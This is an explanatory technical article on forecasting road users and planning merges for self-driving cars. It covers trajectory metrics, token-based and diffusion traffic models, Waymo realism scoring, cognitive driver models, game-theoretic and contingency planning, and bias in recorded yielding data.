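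But the measure can favour a model that misses the dangerous future. Suppose model A returns six slightly different versions of the pedestrian waiting. Its error is 0.1 metres when the pedestrian waits and 3 metres when the pedestrian steps out. Model B places people less precisely, but one of its six futures is a crossing. Its error is 0.3 metres for waiting and 0.5 metres for stepping out. With 5% of pedestrians stepping out, the averages are

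$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.245 \text{ m}, \qquad \text{B: } 0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.31 \text{ m}.$$

Model A scores better, although it never forecasts a crossing. minADE also ignores the probabilities a model assigns to its forecasts, so model B would score the same if it gave the crossing a probability of one in a million. The measure doesn't penalise absurd forecasts either, as long as another forecast is close to the actual path.

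Benchmarks therefore also report measures such as the miss rate, the share of cases in which no forecast comes close enough to the recorded path. The measures can rank models differently. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) report tests on Waymo's motion dataset in which one version of Wayformer had a slightly lower minADE than their own model (0.545 metres against 0.551) but a higher miss rate (12.3% against 10.6%).

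### From transformer forecasters to motion as language

Wayformer and most other recent forecasters are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The network represents each road user and each piece of lane as a list of numbers, then updates every list with a weighted mix of the others, an operation called attention. Training sets the weights, so an oncoming car can strongly affect the forecast for a turning car while a parked van two streets away has almost no effect. Older networks represented the scene as an image-like grid. Hagedorn and colleagues note that separate lists make it easier to see which road user influenced a forecast.

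Many of these forecasters produce each trajectory in one step, so one car's predicted position after three seconds cannot depend on what another car is predicted to do after two. MotionLM, which Seff and colleagues developed at Waymo, instead predicts the future step by step, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. Each motion token represents a small movement over half a second, encoded as a change from the previous movement, so the zero token means "continue as before". There are 13 options along each of two axes, which gives a vocabulary of $13 \times 13 = 169$ tokens.

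At each step the model gives every road user a probability distribution over the 169 tokens, draws one token for each, and moves them all. The probability of a whole scene is the product

$$p(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S),$$

where $S$ is the starting scene, $a_t^n$ is the token for road user $n$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ stands for everyone's earlier tokens. Within one half-second the road users choose independently. At the narrow gap, both cars may therefore edge forward in the first step. In the next step, each car's distribution takes into account that the other has moved, and one of them will usually brake. Half a second is a reasonable interval because attentive drivers need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes, according to research that Seff and colleagues cite.

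Seff and colleagues compared MotionLM with a version in which road users do not react to each other after the start. That version forecast two road users in the same space in 4.0% of cases, against 2.9% for the full model. In one of these forecasts, a turning car drove through a pedestrian on the crossing. In the full model's more sensible scenes, a pedestrian waited and walked behind a passing car, and a turning car most likely let a cyclist pass but sometimes completed the turn before the cyclist arrived. To produce a forecast, MotionLM draws hundreds of such scenes and groups them into six, each with a probability. It can also forecast how others would respond to a particular plan of the ego vehicle, as the next section describes.

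*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea mainly for simulation. It builds its vocabulary by cutting recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and keeping a representative set. It also cuts the map into pieces of up to 5 metres and learns how roads continue by training to predict the next piece. Each step takes under 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time simulation. A version trained only on nuPlan data scored 0.72 for realism on Waymo data from other places. Versions trained on Waymo data scored 0.75 to 0.76 on the 2024 leaderboard, so much of what the model learns about traffic carries over to new places.

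SMART picks its tokens from recorded movements, so a swerve sharper than any recorded has no token, and a few tokens may come from tracking errors. In *TrajTok*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead lay a grid over the possible movements. They drop isolated cells that probably contain noise, fill in empty cells next to common movements, and add the mirror image of every trajectory. This gives about 8,000 tokens for vehicles and about 3,000 each for pedestrians and cyclists. The grid for pedestrians extends 2 metres to each side, twice as far as for cyclists, because a person on foot can step sideways. The new tokens raised the realism score of their SMART baseline from 0.7814 to 0.7852 on the 2025 leaderboard. This small gain doesn't show whether rare movements became more realistic, because the score mostly reflects common driving.

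### Learning to recover from drift

Next-token models suffer from covariate shift, as imitation-trained planners do. One remedy is to let the model drive during training and teach it to return to the recorded path. This fails at junctions. If the recorded driver turned left and the model happens to turn right, the lesson becomes "swerve back across the junction", which no sensible driver would do. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, solve the problem with a method called CAT-K, for "closest among top K". At each step, the method takes the $K$ tokens that the model considers most likely and chooses the one that ends nearest to the recorded position:

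$$c_t = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, \text{top-}K} \; d\bigl(f(s_t, c),\, \hat{s}_{t+1}\bigr)$$

Here $f(s_t, c)$ is the position that token $c$ leads to from the current position $s_t$, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the next recorded position, and $d$ is the distance between them. The simulated car makes errors typical of the model but still turns left when the recorded driver did. Training then raises the probability of the token, now chosen from the whole vocabulary, that best returns the car to the recorded path.

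A larger $K$ keeps the car closer to the recording. With $K = 1$ the car follows the model's first choice at every step, and with $K = 2{,}048$, the size of the whole token vocabulary, it follows the recording almost exactly. Values around 32 to 40 worked best. Fine-tuning with $K = 5$ made the model worse, and drawing randomly from the top five tokens was worse still, cutting realism from 0.758 to 0.648.

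On the 2024 leaderboard, a SMART model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after CAT-K fine-tuning, ahead of a 102-million-parameter version at 0.7614. The original small model scored 0.7591. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues raised that to 0.7671 by thoroughly tuning its ordinary training. CAT-K added the remaining 0.0031, more than the 0.0023 gained by making the original model 14 times bigger.

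### Diffusion models and control over the traffic

Diffusion models, the type of model that generates nuPlan-R's learned traffic, remove the noise from all road users' trajectories together, so the trajectories can be compatible with one another, as they must be at the narrow gap. Engineers can also steer the denoising, for example by nudging one car towards the ego vehicle at every step to create a near miss.

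If a traffic model generates eight seconds of motion at once, the other cars cannot react when the planner does something unexpected. Peng and colleagues tested such a model on nuPlan's hard scenes, and 8.9% of the simulated vehicles collided with the ego vehicle, compared with 1.5% when the vehicles replayed their recordings. Their own traffic model gives each moment of each trajectory its own noise level, low for the past and high for the future. The model can then insert the planner's latest move and revise only what comes after it. This reduced the collision rate to 1.45%.

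The same test shows that well-behaved traffic need not be realistic. IDM vehicles never left the mapped driving area, whereas 4.4% of the recorded vehicles and 4.8% of the diffusion vehicles did. Yet IDM vehicles respond only to the car directly ahead, so they hit the ego vehicle in 2.3% of cases, more often than the diffusion vehicles did.

Restarting the diffusion process at every time step makes the traffic reactive, but it is slow and lets errors build up. *SceneDiffuser* (2024) reports that replanning this often clearly reduced realism. Spreading the removal of noise over successive time steps reduced how much errors built up and needed a sixteenth of the computation.

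Diffusion models still score lower than next-token models on realism. In a comparison in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the diffusion models SceneDiffuser and VBD score 0.703 and 0.720, while the best next-token model scores 0.786. Lu and colleagues accept a lower score for their own model, 0.715, in exchange for control. The model uses a method related to diffusion and has separate settings for safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration, so an engineer can make a simulated driver more cautious in an otherwise similar scene.

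Such settings need checking. An early version of the model seemed to respond very strongly to the lower-speed setting, but it did so by stopping 76% of the steered road users. In the final version, the steered road users kept about 95% of their recorded speed.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Most of these realism scores come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. An entry receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Each scene has up to 128 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic must have separate models that do not coordinate within a time step, so in principle engineers could replace the planner without changing the traffic model.

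Only one future took place, so Waymo measures how probable that recorded future is according to the 32 simulated ones. For the speed of one car, the scoring program sorts the simulated speeds into bins and finds the share that fall in the same bin as the recorded speed. If 8 of 32 do so at one moment and 2 of 32 at another, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.0625. The program averages their logarithms and converts back, which gives $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0625} = 0.125$. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.156, so a few badly matched moments lower the score a lot. Simulating the same future 32 times is also risky, because it puts all the probability in one bin at each moment, and the recorded speed may fall in another.

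The program repeats this for three groups of measures and takes a weighted average. *TerraZero* (2026) gives the weights as 0.20 for motion, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for the map. Motion covers speed, acceleration and turning. Interaction covers collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision. The map group covers the distance to the road edge, leaving the road and, since 2025, running red lights. A perfect score of 1 is impossible because the scoring is designed not to require a car to brake at exactly the recorded moment. Under the 2023 rules, even 32 copies of the recorded future scored 0.722.

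Zhang, Jia and colleagues list the top 15 entries of the 2025 challenge. The table shows some of them.

| Rank | Entry | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 1.299 |
| 2 | TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 1.318 |
| 3 | unimotion | 0.7851 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.919 | 1.304 |
| 4 | SMART with CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 1.307 |
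| 14 | llm2ad | 0.7779 | 0.485 | 0.805 | 0.911 | 1.283 |
| 15 | UniTFormer | 0.7776 | 0.489 | 0.800 | 0.914 | 1.359 |

The scores of the first and fifteenth entries differ by less than 0.01, and the entry with the lowest minADE among the 15 came fourteenth. Scores from different years are not comparable. The score for SMART with CAT-K rose from 0.7702 in 2024 to 0.7846 in 2025, while its motion and interaction scores were almost unchanged. Nearly all of the rise came from the map group, to which Waymo had added the red-light measure.

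Several teams, including the winners, now fine-tune SMART by reinforcement learning. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the reward. The RLFTSim entry in 2025 scored 0.7844, just below CAT-K, which does not optimise the score directly. A higher score is also weaker evidence of more realistic traffic when the model was trained on that score.

Waymo is not hosting formal challenges in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. SMART-R1's 0.7855 was still the highest score in the comparison that Lu and colleagues published in July 2026. They give 0.833 for a replay of the recorded future. That figure appears to date from 2024, before the red-light measure was introduced, so the remaining gap of about 0.05 is only approximate.

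The score provides little information about rare and dangerous behaviour. If a driver has a 1% chance of doing something reckless, there is a 72% chance ($0.99^{32}$) that none of the 32 simulations includes it. The simulation leaves out road users who enter after the first moment, so nobody can step out from behind a parked van unless a sensor had already detected them. The time-to-collision and red-light measures apply only to vehicles, so the red-light measure doesn't cover pedestrians who cross against the signal. Some teams in 2023 also removed simulated futures that contained collisions, which can hide crashes that the planner caused. Montali and colleagues object that real traffic includes distracted drivers and that a poor planner should sometimes crash.

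### Models of how people perceive and decide

Human-factors researchers model how a person notices something, judges it and acts, and then compare the model with experiments or recorded conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) treats these cognitive models as a separate family from models that learn only from data. Cognitive models are appealing because a correct account of how people react might still hold in emergencies that hardly appear in recordings.

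Evidence accumulation is the best-established idea. A person deciding whether to cross gathers noisy evidence for and against, and acts once the total $x$ reaches a threshold:

$$dx = v(t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift $v(t)$ is the strength of the evidence at each moment, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. Without the noise, a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2 per second give a decision after half a second, while a drift of 0.5 per second takes two seconds. Responses should therefore be slower and more varied in ambiguous situations than in clear ones.

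Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, used a driving simulator to study left turns across oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often. They also took longer to decide when the oncoming car was further away in time, but not when it was further away in distance. An evidence accumulation model reproduced both the choices and the spread of response times, and it predicted results for conditions left out of the fitting. Pekkanen and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to pedestrians in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*. In their model, a car adds evidence that crossing is safe when it slows down or explicitly signals that it will yield. A pedestrian may therefore cross early because the gap is large, or hesitate and cross late once the car has clearly slowed.

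Yielding involves two people, each trying to work out what the other will do. In *Explaining Human Interactions on the Road by Large-Scale Integration of Computational Psychological Theory*, Markkula and colleagues (2023) combined evidence accumulation, noisy perception, beliefs about the other person's intentions and game theory in one model to explain behaviour seen at real crossings, such as drivers stopping earlier than they need to and pedestrians hesitating even though a car is giving way. Only the full model reproduced this behaviour, and it also predicted who went first in a separate dataset. That prediction is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the original data, though it covers only encounters between one driver and one pedestrian.

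Engström and colleagues (2022) study the timing of emergency responses in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Settings*. Reaction time is traditionally measured from a stimulus, such as brake lights coming on, but many real conflicts develop gradually and have no clear starting point. They instead measure from the moment events begin to contradict what the driver expected. One way to quantify surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the driver assigned to what happened. If the driver gave a pedestrian a 5% chance of stepping out and the pedestrian does so, the surprise is 3.0. If the driver gave it a 50% chance, the surprise is only 0.7, and the driver has probably slowed down already. The model predicts that drivers respond faster when surprising evidence builds up faster. Engström and colleagues fitted a simple version to drivers' responses in real crashes and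 near-crashes. They also suggest that a learned forecaster could supply the probabilities.

Active inference extends the idea from reacting to planning ahead. In *Resolving Uncertainty on the Fly* (2024), Engström and colleagues model a driver who chooses actions that both lead towards a goal and reduce uncertainty. The model predicts that a driver will be cautious when passing an object that blocks the view, even when no danger is visible, and that a driver busy with a second task will look back at the road as uncertainty grows. Simulations produced humanlike behaviour in both situations, but results from two chosen scenarios are weaker support than accurate predictions on new data would be.

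These models matter for testing planners because a simulated driver who reacts too fast can make a risky planner look safe. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the simulated driver starts braking after 0.5 seconds and a real one would need 1.5, the simulated car has 15 metres more in which to slow down. The challenge does not measure reaction times directly, so a traffic model could score well and still react too fast. Cognitive models cannot yet replace learned traffic, because each covers a narrow situation and a simulator needs dozens of road users on any map. Cyclists are a particular gap, since the experiments described here involve drivers and pedestrians.

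### Does a more accurate forecast produce better driving?

PDM-Closed led the nuPlan benchmark in 2023 while assuming that every other road user would keep a constant speed and direction, which is about the crudest forecast possible. Either nuPlan's scenes rarely require a better forecast, or frequent replanning makes up for a poor one.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected different forecasters to planners in a simulator and compared forecast error with driving quality. Error on a fixed dataset was a poor guide to driving quality, because changing the forecaster changes how the car drives and therefore how others respond. Computing time also mattered, since a slow forecast can delay the car's reactions enough to outweigh the benefit of greater accuracy. Average error also gives every road user the same weight,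 although a 2-metre error may be harmless for a car behind and a half-metre error can place a pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the road.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues provide related evidence about the ego vehicle's own path. They fine-tuned one learned planner in different ways, let it drive in 880 recorded scenes, and measured error as its distance from the human driver's path.

| Fine-tuning | Error (m) | Collisions | Left the road |
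|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Following the model's first choice | 1.18 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| CAT-K with $K = 3$ | 1.31 | 4.2% | 0.35% |

The version with the lowest error left the road about four times as often as the CAT-K version. The percentages correspond to about 12 scenes against 3, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues attribute the first version's low error to averaging over different possible manoeuvres, the same fault that produced the useless 5-metre answer in the first section. Compared with no fine-tuning, lower error did go with fewer collisions. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that reducing error can help or harm, depending on how the planner achieves it.

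Realism scores have a similar weakness as a guide to driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a CAT-K model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mostly by self-play, which a later section covers. The CAT-K model had the highest realism score, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play agents, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its drives. Part of the difference may arise because realistic traffic should include some human error, while a planner should avoid it. But human drivers rarely crash in a few seconds of driving, so a traffic model that collides more often than they do is making errors of its own, and a planner trained in its traffic will learn to plan for them.

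## Choosing a manoeuvre when other drivers react to it

Most self-driving systems run the behaviour model before the planner, as Hagedorn and colleagues note. The forecast therefore leaves out how people would react to the planner's choice. This matters little on an empty road, but in dense traffic it can stop the car altogether.

### How a correct forecast can stop a car

Suppose a ramp joins a lane where cars travel at 10 m/s with gaps of 15 metres between them. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long and its planner requires 10 metres of free road in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 25 metres. The behaviour model forecasts that the cars will keep their current spacing, which is correct as long as nobody merges. The forecast therefore contains no gap of 25 metres, and the ego vehicle waits at the end of the ramp until the traffic thins. But if one driver slowed by 1 m/s for ten seconds,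 the gap ahead of that driver would grow to 25 metres.

Trautman and Krause studied the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), which looks at robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. The area where each person might be grows with every second of the forecast until it covers the whole floor. Trautman argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that better forecasts of individuals would reduce this uncertainty but would not solve the problem. If people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of each path would show no opening, although they would move apart for a robot that kept coming.

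Trautman tested this with a robot in a university cafeteria at peak hours, over 488 runs. A planner that modelled people and the robot as making room for each other did about as well as human remote operators, at densities approaching one person per square metre. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so excessive caution can be dangerous as well as slow. The argument about forecasts also applies to roads, because it depends only on whether people make room, but the safety figures do not, because people on roads move faster and need longer to stop.

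An invented merge shows what the missing reaction does to a decision. A completed merge is worth +1 and waiting is worth 0. A conflict, in which the other driver does not yield and someone has to brake hard or swerve, is worth −10. If the other driver yields with probability $p$, committing to the merge is worth

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-10) = 11p - 10,$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose 30% of drivers slow down here when nobody merges. A forecast that ignores the merge then gives $p = 0.3$ and a value of −6.7. Suppose also that 80% would yield if the ego vehicle merged now. The true value of committing is −1.2, so the planner is right not to commit, but it greatly underestimates how willing people are to let the car in.

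### Planning on the other driver's best reply

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the reaction inside the planning problem. Let $x^0$ be the current state of the road, $u_R$ the ego vehicle's planned steering and acceleration, and $u_H$ the human driver's. Each side has a reward, $R_R$ or $R_H$, which adds up things like progress and distance from other cars. The human's best reply to a plan is

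$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H),$$

and the ego vehicle chooses the plan that works out best once the human has made that reply:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\bigr).$$

The car carries out the first action of the plan, observes what happens and solves the problem again. Sadigh and colleagues find $R_H$ with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make recorded human driving close to optimal.

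The method assumes that the human knows the car's plan for the next moments, treats it as fixed and responds as the learned reward predicts. It also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work out the human's best response to every plan it considers. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, warns that real-time planning gets harder as the models of people become more complex.

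The resulting behaviour was new for a planner without hand-written signals. The car merged in front of a human driver, using a plan that relied on the driver braking. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly, which prompted the human to go first. Dragan reports that in tests with people in a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated the human as a moving obstacle. But the reward measures the car's own objective, so this result does not show that the human was better off or the driving was safer.

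The best-reply formula also gives only one reply. If the human's reward puts a heavy weight on avoiding collisions, the best reply to a car that cuts in is always to brake. In the invented merge, this means $p = 1$ and a value of +1, so the ego vehicle commits every time and conflicts with one driver in five.

### Games with more than one solution

Sadigh and colleagues' model is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game in which the ego vehicle moves first and the human responds. In a fuller game, each driver chooses while anticipating the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own.

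A merge typically has two equilibria. If the ego vehicle goes, the other driver does best to yield, and if the other driver keeps going, the ego vehicle does best to wait. The theory does not establish which equilibrium a given pair of drivers will reach. The leader–follower version assumes they reach the one that favours the leader. Dragan gives three reasons not to model people as solving the full game: there can be several equilibria, the calculation is intractable, and people do not make everyday decisions that way.

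Some newer planners keep several equilibria and prepare for each. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, describes a design that solves a small game for a lane merge and turns each equilibrium into a separate branch of the plan. According to the review, game-based planners in general are very sensitive to the costs they attribute to other drivers, so a planner can solve its game exactly and still mispredict what another driver will do. They also take too long to solve games with many road users in dense traffic, unless they simplify those games.

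### Networks that plan and forecast together

Neural networks can choose a manoeuvre without explicitly solving a game. Hagedorn and colleagues group systems by whether the plan depends on the forecast, the forecast depends on the plan, or the network produces both jointly. When the forecast depends on the plan, the behaviour model predicts what other road users would do given that plan, which is called an ego-conditioned forecast. The token-based model MotionLM can make one by fixing the ego vehicle's tokens and sampling everyone else's as usual. The planner then compares several candidate plans, each with its own forecast.

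*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested a planner of this kind in simulated merges. The planner completed 75% of merges into an adjacent lane, compared with 37.5% to 62.5% for four alternatives, and took slightly less time. In a merge from a ramp where the approaching car did not yield, it waited until the lane was safe. The study lists 20 runs per method, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/16. If there were 16 runs, the planner completed 12 merges and the best alternative completed 10, a difference too small to establish much.

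Joint networks produce the plan and the forecasts in one step. Diffusion Planner, which did well in nuPlan-R's learned traffic, generates the ego vehicle's trajectory together with those of a fixed number of nearby vehicles. Flow Planner, from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), generates only the ego vehicle's trajectory, and anything it has learned about how others react stays implicit in the network.

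Flow Planner begins with random noise and moves it in four steps towards a plausible human trajectory. During training, the network sometimes receives the scene without its neighbouring vehicles, so it learns a direction of movement for both cases. When planning, it combines the two:

$$\tilde v = (1-\omega)\,v_{\text{without}} + \omega\,v_{\text{with}}$$

The best setting was $\omega = 1.8$. If a component of the movement is 10 without neighbours and 8 with them, the result is $-0.8 \times 10 + 1.8 \times 8 = 6.4$. The formula exaggerates the neighbours' effect on the plan but does not estimate how they would react to it.

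The table shows results on nuPlan's 1,118 scenes and on the full InterPlan set of 335 scenes. The InterPlan scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because those came from 80 scenes. "Rule-based refinement" means that hand-written rules adjust the network's output.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 92.12 | – |
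| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 52.90 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 61.82 |
| Flow Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.31 | 92.38 | – |
| GameFormer, without refinement | 13.32 | 8.69 | – |
| GameFormer, with refinement | 79.94 | 79.78 | – |

Flow Planner leads Diffusion Planner by less than a point on nuPlan but by almost nine on InterPlan, where most scenes involve close interaction. It scored only 43.57 in InterPlan's scenes with jaywalking pedestrians. Most of its gain over a simpler version of the network came from processing lanes, road users and the plan in separate layers, which raised the InterPlan score from 46.25 to 58.22. Exaggerating the influence of neighbouring road users added another 3.6 points. GameFormer, a network built on game theory, depends almost entirely on the refinement step that follows it.

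Flow Planner produces about 12 plans a second on an A6000 workstation graphics processor, barely more than the 10 its developers consider necessary in a real car. The surrounding vehicles in its tests replay a recording or follow simple rules, so a high score does not show that the network has learned when a real driver would yield, which is the main uncertainty in merging.

### Why recorded merges overstate yielding

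A network can learn about yielding only from the merges in its training data, and people choose when to merge. Consider 200 recorded encounters at the invented ramp. The approaching driver slows down in 60 of them and does not in the other 140. The people on the ramp wait to see whether the driver slows, and they merge only in those 60 encounters. In 57 of them, the driver lets them in.

A forecast that ignores the merge uses all 200 encounters and gives $60/200 = 0.3$. A forecast conditioned on a merge uses the 60 encounters that contain one and gives $57/60 = 0.95$, which makes committing worth +0.45. But the ego vehicle is about to merge before anyone has slowed. If it did so in all 200 encounters, 160 drivers would yield, a share of 0.8. In statistical notation, the recordings provide

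$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = 0.95, \quad \text{while the planner needs} \quad P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.8,$$

where $do$ means that the car merges regardless of what led people to merge in the data. In the recordings the slowing caused the merge, and the forecast treats the merge as the cause of the slowing. A planner that relies on it expects to gain 0.45 per merge and loses 1.2. A million more recordings would leave the estimate at 0.95, because nobody in them merges in front of the other kind of driver.

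Forecasting step by step removes part of the error. In MotionLM, each road user's next movement depends only on what has already happened, so a merge planned for three seconds from now cannot make another car slow down after one second. But the network then has to forecast how a car that has not slowed will respond to a merge in front of it, a situation the recordings lack. The recordings may also omit the cue the merging driver used. If the approaching driver waved or flashed their headlights but the data contain only positions and speeds, the network will learn to treat the merge as the cause of the yielding.

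Testing against replayed traffic introduces the same error. If a car in the recording slowed to let a human driver merge, it slows at the same moment in the test, however abruptly the ego vehicle merges.

Experiments can measure how other drivers respond directly, because the experimenter decides when the car merges. Sadigh and colleagues did this on a small scale in a simulator, where people may brake differently because nobody can be hurt. On real roads, an operator could randomly vary small, safe choices, such as signalling half a second sooner, and compare how often people yield.

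### A start that the car can abandon

So far the ego vehicle has had only two options, but human drivers usually have a third, which is to signal, drift towards the lane and watch how other drivers react. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this kind of nudging as a way to get cars in the next lane to slow down. Nudging also lets the driver find out whether those cars will slow down.

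Suppose that a gentle start makes the other driver's response clear in time, and that returning to the ramp costs 0.2. If 80% of drivers yield, the gentle start is worth

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = +0.76,$$

compared with −1.2 for committing at once. The table repeats the calculation for the two mistaken forecasts.

| Source of the forecast | Chance of yielding | Value of committing | Value of a gentle start |
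|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the merge | 0.3 | −6.7 | +0.16 |
| True response | 0.8 | −1.2 | +0.76 |
| Recorded merges | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.94 |

The gentle start has the highest value in every row, so a planner with this option makes the right choice even with a bad forecast. Committing is worthwhile only if more than 91% of drivers yield, while a gentle start is worthwhile if more than about 17% do. Being able to back out can therefore help more than a better behaviour model.

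Contingency planning builds this option into the calculation. An ordinary planner chooses one course of action $a$ that has to serve for every possible response $k$. A contingency planner chooses a shared first stretch $a$ and a separate continuation $b_k$ for each response:

$$\max_a \sum_k P(k)\,V(a,k) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \max_a \sum_k P(k)\,\max_{b_k} V(a, b_k, k)$$

$V$ is the value of the outcome. In the merge, $a$ is the drift towards the lane, and the continuations are completing the merge and returning to the ramp. The first stretch has to be the same for all responses, because the car cannot yet tell the responses apart. Zheng and colleagues use the term "branching time" for the moment when the continuations separate. Many planners fix this time in advance, which can make the car too cautious or leave it too little time to react, so some newer planners compute it while driving.

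A car that starts half a metre from the lane line and drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s reaches it in one second. If the other driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car reaches the line before it can detect a reaction. To detect one in time, it has to start further from the line or drift more slowly.

Responses are also ambiguous. Dragan describes a planner that keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type of driver $\theta$ and updates it after every observed action $u_H$:

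$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P(u_H \mid x^0, u_R, \theta)$$

In the invented merge, suppose that 90% of the drivers who would yield slow visibly after the gentle start, but so do 20% of those who would not. The chance that a driver who slows will yield is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.76} \approx 0.95,$$

which is high enough to justify completing the merge. The gentle start is now worth $0.72 - 0.04 \times 10 - 0.24 \times 0.2 \approx +0.27$ instead of +0.76, and 4% of attempts end in conflict. If 40% of the unwilling drivers slowed, the chance would be only 0.90. The gentle start would then be worth $0.72 - 0.08 \times 10 - 0.20 \times 0.2 = -0.12$, so the car would do better to wait on the ramp. Much of the benefit of a gentle start thus depends on reading the reaction correctly.

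Some planners choose actions partly to learn about the other driver. Dragan's version adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the driver's type. The car then nudges towards the next lane to see whether the driver brakes, as an attentive driver would, or carries on, as a distracted one would. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that such probing identified drivers significantly better than passive observation did. In a simulated ramp merge from *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner that probed after 0.6 seconds found that the other driver was cautious and merged in front, while planners that did not probe merged behind. This was a single scenario picked to show the benefit, and the planner already had a model of the simulated driver's type.

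Computing time depends mainly on the number of branches. With three possible responses from each of four cars there are 81 combinations, and a second decision point raises this to 6,561. According to Zheng and colleagues, recent solvers handle dense scenes with hidden road users in tens of milliseconds, but only if the planner limits the tree of branches. Limiting the tree may remove a dangerous branch. The plan is also safe only for the responses in the tree, so a planner that prepares for a driver to yield or hold their speed may have no safe response if the driver accelerates to close the gap.

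### Timid cars and assertive cars

A planner that underestimates how readily other drivers yield blocks traffic. Dragan mentions cars that never get to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. Drivers behind may then overtake in awkward places, and a score that counts only the ego vehicle's own collisions leaves out that risk. Hesitating partway through a manoeuvre can be worse than waiting. In one nuPlan left turn, Diffusion Planner entered the junction slowly and collided with an oncoming car that was turning right into the same road. Flow Planner entered faster and was out of the way before that car arrived.

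A planner that overestimates how readily other drivers will yield relies on them to prevent a crash. Most drivers are attentive, so this can work for a long time, and each successful merge looks like evidence that the planner was right. It fails when the other driver is looking at a phone. Simulators can hide the problem because vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model are never distracted. nuPlan's closed-loop score also doesn't measure how hard other vehicles have to brake.

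Even a safe merge inconveniences the driver who makes room. In the invented merge, if yielding reduced the combined reward of that driver and the cars behind by 1, a gentle start would be worth $0.76 - 0.8 = -0.04$ to everyone together, although it would still be worth +0.76 to the ego vehicle. The best-reply formula does not distinguish between considerate and selfish influence. The same calculation, with only the reward changed, made the car back up to let someone go first in one case and block two lanes to push a driver into a third in another.

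### Will people exploit a car that always yields?

One argument for assertive driving is that people will take advantage of self-driving cars if they know the cars always brake. Other drivers can then cut in and pedestrians can step out without risk, and traffic in a city full of such cars might hardly move. The best-reply model supports this argument, since the best reply to a car that always yields is to go first.

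The invented numbers also apply with the roles reversed. A driver who cuts in front of the self-driving car gains 1 if the car yields and loses 10 if it does not, so cutting in is worthwhile on average when the car yields more than 91% of the time. To deter people through this risk alone, the car would have to refuse to brake in about one case in eleven, which no operator could defend, especially when the other person is a pedestrian.

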